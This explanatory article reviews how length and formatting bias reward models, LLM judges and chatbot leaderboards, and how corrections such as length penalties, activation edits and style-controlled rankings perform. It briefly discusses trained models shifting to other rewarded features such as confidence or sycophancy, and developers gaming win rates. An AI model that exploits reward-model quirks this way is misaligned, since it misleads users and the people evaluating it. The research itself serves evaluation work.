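| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
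| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training with the penalty raised confidence and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA. Training without it left both at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Sycophancy did not change significantly, so the experiment supports only a shift towards confidence.

Sycophancy could still shift in other settings. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to people who described a personal conflict online, replies that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour them. But when the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, the verdict had no reliable link to length.

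The training experiment is weaker evidence about removing a bias than about adding one. At the highest penalty, cutting 34 tokens saved 2.7 points, enough on the Bradley–Terry scale to outweigh a 94% preference for the longer answer. Skywork-Llama-8B had also penalised verbose answers in the mathematics test, so it is unclear how much bias towards length there was to remove. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers left less room for reasoning, rather than because the reward model favoured confidence. Training on the length penalty alone would be a useful control. If confidence rose just as much without the reward model, its scores for confidence could not be the cause.

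A second test used published corrections with best-of-N selection. One correction estimates how reward varies with length across a collection of responses and subtracts that trend. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four modern reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before. Reward models are used to choose between responses to the same prompt, so those choices can become more biased even as the correlation across prompts disappears.

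Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting preference-based training and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward model, using at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. Those reports would reveal a shift to any of those three features, but not to an unmeasured feature.

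### Editing the network instead of the score

Two methods from 2026 change a reward model's internal activity while it reads a response, without further training. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets Markdown formatting. The team generated 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and ran them through a reward model. They found the features that responded to Markdown with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then chose the ten that responded most strongly and consistently. When the reward model scores a new response, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero and rebuilds the activity from the rest.

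In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) target five features together: length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Their method, CIRM, finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with each feature. It then fixes each of these neurons at its median value, so its activity no longer varies between responses.

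The table gives results on RM-Bench. GRM is a family of small reward models, and the two studies used different versions of it. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 41.6 |
| Skywork | SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 27.4 |
| GRM, first version | None | 87.6 | 68.2 | 39.1 | 48.5 |
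| GRM, first version | SteerRM | 83.3 | 68.1 | 44.8 | 38.5 |
| GRM, second version | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| GRM, second version | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 22.8 |
| FsfairX | Length trend removed | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 |

SteerRM removes more of the bias. Across six reward models built on Llama, it raised Hard accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points, lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 points on average, and changed Normal accuracy by about one point. A sizeable gap remains, which is to be expected when only Markdown is corrected, because one of the three Hard pairings differs only in length and another differs in both length and formatting.

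CIRM kept accuracy almost intact, mostly because it changed so little. If a model's Easy score depends partly on a preference for long, formatted text, removing that preference should lower the score. Shinoda and colleagues instead present the stable Easy scores as a sign that their method avoids the usual trade-off. On FsfairX, the gap between the splits grew slightly. Shinoda and colleagues suggest this may be because their tuning procedure selected only 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, compared with about 21,000 in GRM.

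The simplest correction in the table, a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character, did better on this benchmark. It narrowed FsfairX's gap by about 16 points and slightly raised its Normal accuracy. Removing the length trend, the same published method that Lamparth and colleagues tested, overcorrected FsfairX and reversed its bias, but it brought GRM's two splits to within three points of each other.

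SteerRM has this problem too when its features come from a different model. A reward model called Tulu scored 86.4% on Easy and 44.2% on Hard with its own ten features. With the features found in Skywork, it scored 54.2% on Easy and 62.3% on Hard, and its Normal accuracy fell from 73.6% to 63.4%. Sun and colleagues interpret the gains on Hard as evidence that formatting features transfer between models. The loss on Normal, where both responses have the same style, shows that the transferred edit also removed information about quality.

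They also argue that a sparse autoencoder is essential, because a cruder edit failed. That edit subtracted the average difference in activity between Markdown and plain responses from every response. On Skywork, it raised Hard accuracy to 81.5% but cut Easy accuracy to 20.8% and Normal accuracy to 54.0%. This was not a fair test of simpler methods, because the edit subtracted the same amount from plain responses as from formatted ones, pushing plain text into a state the network had probably never encountered. The length probe, which doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, removes only what is present in each response, and it lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 by less than one point.

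RM-Bench also shows only how a reward model ranks rewritten responses. RATE's double rewrites could measure the effect of length on the scores themselves, and a search like UNMASK's could suggest other features to check. Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected reward models to choose training examples for language models. When FsfairX chose the examples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CIRM shortened the model's answers by only 1% on average, while the length penalty shortened them by 21%. CIRM raised the share of answers that a language-model judge preferred to those of a reference model, from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the length penalty lowered it to 46.9%. The difference may mean that CIRM led to better answers, or that the judge also prefers longer ones.

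## Adjusting chatbot rankings for length and style

A judge that prefers long answers can also distort the public leaderboards that rank chatbots. These leaderboards use pairwise comparisons, often called battles, in which two chatbots answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. On AlpacaEval the judge is a language model, while on Chatbot Arena it is the person who wrote the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, can turn the results into ratings. On the usual scale, a chatbot with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

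A chatbot's rating reflects everything that wins it votes, including the length of its answers. Leaderboards can correct for this without changing the judge by using a regression to estimate how much of each chatbot's success is associated with the length or style of its answers.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo supplies a baseline answer to each, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. For a tested model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, the team fitted

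P(m preferred to b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length gap / SD of length gaps) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The logistic function turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The three terms have different jobs:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term depends on how much longer the tested model's answer is. The tanh function flattens out towards 1, so each extra stretch of text counts for less than the one before. Each model has its own coefficient, φ.
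- The instruction term allows for the fact that the baseline finds some tasks harder than others. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, which the team estimated from all the models together, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly the tested model's results vary with it.

Suppose a chatbot has a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8 and an instruction term of 0.1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Length adds 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, bringing the total to 0.31, which gives a 58% chance of winning. If the answers were equally long, the length term would be zero, the total would be −0.3, and the chance of winning would fall to 43%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these equal-length predictions over all 805 instructions.

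The regression can separate length from ability only because the length gap varies between instructions. If a model's answers were always longer by the same amount, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether the model won comparisons because of its length or its ability.

### Gaming and agreement with human rankings

Length control made AlpacaEval much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to "answer with as much detail as possible", its raw win rate rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. With length control, the rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. The correction also moved an older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places in the ranking.

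The table compares the method with two alternatives. The third column gives the standard deviation of a model's win rates under the concise, standard and verbose prompts, relative to their size. The last column shows how many percentage points a cheating developer could gain by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with verbosity | Gain from cutting answers |
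|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Longer and shorter answers averaged separately | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The correlation improved from 0.94 to 0.98 in a test of 38 models, with a p-value of 0.07, so the result is promising but not conclusive. The models tested are also long out of date.

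The trick in the last column works because the model does badly when its answers are short and well when they are about as long as the baseline's. The regression therefore attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Without a safeguard, this raised a weak win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The team added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. This reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

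### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes on Chatbot Arena. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, the regression uses the relative difference between answers A and B,

(feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

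which is then put on a common scale. A gap of 20 tokens hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02), but it matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33).

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer on this scale had about 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 = 1.28). Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with longer answers. Style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

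The platform, now called Arena, has since extended the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the answer's emoji count and emotional tone. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two more terms to the regression in May 2026 for battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier replies.

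Removing the effect of an answer's position on the screen is easy to defend, because position has nothing to do with quality. Removing the advantage for models from the same organisation is harder to defend, because an answer that fits the earlier conversation may be more useful, and removing the effect of length is harder to defend than either.

### Votes in the French arena

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) provides the most detailed current evidence. It analyses 137,293 battles on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas is affiliated with the platform. Its users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote, sometimes after several turns. The analysis excludes ties and any text that appeared after the vote. It measures readability, sentence structure and lexical diversity as well as formatting and length.

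Their regression has a term for each of 116 models and a term for the difference between the two answers on each feature. As in the regressions on undergraduate marks, each coefficient describes one feature with the others held constant. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when each formatting feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Entered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
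|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column covers only the 127,092 battles with every measurement. On those battles, adding length and language reduces the formatting-only estimate for bold text from +20.4% to +11.0%. In an otherwise even contest, the first figure corresponds to a 54.6% chance of winning and the second to 52.6%. Nearly half of the apparent preference for bold text was therefore shared with length and language.

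Length itself has an estimate of +8.3%. These figures are not directly comparable with Chatbot Arena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference between answers instead of the relative difference. The effect of length may also not be linear. When they split the battles by answer length, extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. If the main regression doesn't capture this curve, its estimate for bold text could include some of the effect of length.

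### Lexical diversity

The estimate for lexical diversity, +16.8%, is larger than the one for bold text. The team measured diversity as the average share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 tokens, which has almost no correlation with length in these answers (0.05). The estimate was +12.7% with another diversity measure, +11.7% after removing common French function words, and +13.3% after removing capitalised words as a rough way to exclude names.

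These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from one quirk of measurement. But they do not show that voters prefer a rich vocabulary for its own sake, because an answer that covers more specific points also uses more distinct words.

The +16.8% should also be read with caution because the same regression includes the share of distinct words in the whole answer, which has an estimate of −26.3%. The +16.8% therefore describes the odd case of answers that vary their words more within short stretches but not over the whole answer. A regression without the whole-answer measure would be easier to interpret.

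### Small gains in accuracy and large changes in rank

The regression with formatting correctly predicts the winner in 63.5% of battles. Adding length raises this to 63.7%, and adding the language features raises it to 64.2%. Together, these additions yield about 900 more correct predictions out of 127,092. These figures come from the same battles used to fit the regression, so the gain on new battles could be smaller.

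Style noticeably affects the ranking. With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models move by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b falls 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rises 43.

Both results can be true because every version of the regression includes a term for each model. Without style features, that term also reflects the votes a model wins through its usual style. Adding style features mostly shifts this effect from the model terms to the style terms. The predictions barely change because they use both sets of terms, but the ratings change because they consist of the model terms alone.

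The size of the correction also depends on which features it controls for. GPT-5.3 rose 18 places when the team controlled only for formatting. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which uses different votes and its own style control, turning that control on in July 2026 moved the model from 47th to 1st.

### Why the estimates are not causal

Zilinskas and colleagues do not claim that adding bold text to an answer would raise its odds of winning by 11%. The votes are consistent with voters liking bold text itself, but also with better answers having a clearer structure and so containing more of it. Models with higher raw ratings do use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), but those ratings come from the same votes, so this correlation also fits both explanations. Models that format more also fall further after adjustment (a correlation of −0.98), but that only confirms that the adjustment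 works as intended.

The term for each model removes stable differences in ability, but not differences in quality among a single model's answers. If a model writes a well-organised answer when it understands a question and a vague paragraph when it does not, the regression will attribute part of the difference in understanding to formatting. It will then subtract that part from the score of every model that habitually uses a lot of formatting.

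The estimates also vary with conversation length and type of task. With all the features included, bold text is associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single turn but only 3.1% after several. This may be because bold text helps people find the main points when they know little else about the two models. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ in other ways. Code blocks are associated with better results in coding tasks (+13.1%) but worse results in writing tasks (−6.1%), a difference that isn't visible in the overall estimate.

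An arena could largely settle how formatting affects votes by randomly assigning voters to see the same answer either with its Markdown or as plain text.

### When longer means more complete

The main objection to length control is that a longer answer, like a longer essay, may be better because it is more complete. In the worked example, adjusting for length lowered the model's chance of winning from 58% to 43%. If the extra text answered a part of the question that the baseline had missed, 58% is the fairer figure. LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The French results give the objection some support, since length matters most among short answers, which are the most likely to leave something out.

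Regression cannot separate padding from useful detail, however precisely the length coefficient is estimated, because it removes the effect of anything correlated with length.

The adjusted ranking can be defended as measuring something different, namely how models compare when their answers are equally long. Dubois and colleagues describe equal length as a simplifying assumption, and their method helps protect against developers who win by making models wordier. Losing some credit for completeness may be acceptable in return. Their results also suggest that this loss was small for the GPT-4 judge. Human voters on Chatbot Arena favoured longer answers too, so removing the judge's whole preference for length could have reduced its agreement with them. Agreement seems to have increased instead, probably because the judge had rewarded length far more than people did.

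The evidence for adjusting human votes is weaker. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven ability benchmarks that do not use votes. The raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 0.703 for the formatting-controlled ranking and 0.635 for the fully controlled ranking. Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and full control lowered it on six. None of these differences is statistically reliable, and ability benchmarks are an imperfect standard for answer quality. But the comparison gives no reason to think that adjustment makes the ranking more accurate.

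Their advice to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, and to state what the adjustment removes, seems right. A model that ranks high on both does not owe its position to the measured style features, while a large gap between a model's two ranks shows that its position depends on the debatable choice to adjust for style. The French leaderboard applies style control by default, so a reader who sees only the default ranking could easily miss how much that choice matters.

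### Judges differ in how they treat length

A fixed penalty for length would also be wrong for many language-model judges, because not all of them favour long answers. In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models' responses to 1,302 Chinese writing tasks. Their judge, based on GPT-4o, scored content, format and overall impression separately and combined the scores with weights suited to each task. The table gives the correlation between response length and overall score.

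| Task | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Fill gaps in an existing text | +0.38 |
| Write from an outline | −0.18 |
| Write on a topic given in one sentence | −0.12 |

The team contrasts the two negative correlations with the common belief that language-model judges favour wordiness. But the correlations are weak and mix different kinds of writing. Fiction scored 5.07 on average and letters 6.02. If the stories were longer than the letters, as seems likely, scores would fall with length even if length had no effect on the judge's scoring. The instructions for the last two tasks also specified an approximate word count, so part of the variation in length came from the tasks.

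In a small editing experiment, researchers repeated up to three paragraphs in each of 50 responses, which made them longer without adding content. The average score fell by 0.49 points on a ten-point scale, and by 0.30 with a simpler judge that chose its own criteria. Neither judge rewarded this padding, but a penalty for repetition could have hidden a preference for length.

### Preferring long texts and misjudging them

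A judge can also make more mistakes on long texts without favouring them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on six datasets of reports, surveys, stories and other texts, averaging over 9,000 tokens. They divided each dataset into four equal groups by length and measured how often four of the stronger judges agreed with experts in each group.

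Length alone is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be. Agreement generally fell with length in research reports in their original layout, scientific surveys, and long chains of reasoning. In a second set of research reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. In creative writing it did not fall, and some judges did better on the longer texts. Clinical reviews showed no clear pattern.

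These results don't show whether the judges prefer longer texts. When a judge compared two texts, the team used their average length, which is the same whichever text the judge chose. If the longer report is better in 50 of 100 pairs of long reports, a judge that always picks the longer one is right 50 times. A judge that picks at random is right about as often, but only the first prefers longer reports. A regression could detect that preference and remove its effect from a ranking, but it could not correct the second judge's errors, because they are unrelated to length.

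Some of the errors that Chen and colleagues found have simple causes. Swapping the order of the two texts often reversed the verdicts of several judges, including GPT-4o-mini's in 78.7% of the creative-writing pairs. Some inputs, especially those with reference material, were too long for a judge to read, and the team counted these as wrong answers.

Individual cases can be harder to classify. One question asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. An answer of about 12,000 tokens covered the software at length but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The team concludes that broad coverage misled the judge, which is plausible, but the judge may have failed to identify which part of the question mattered. In another case, the same judge gave 8.85 to a long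 answer about the wrong technology, apparently because it confused two similar concepts. A short answer with the same mistake might have scored just as well. Cutting the background material from both answers and rescoring them would help show how much length contributed.
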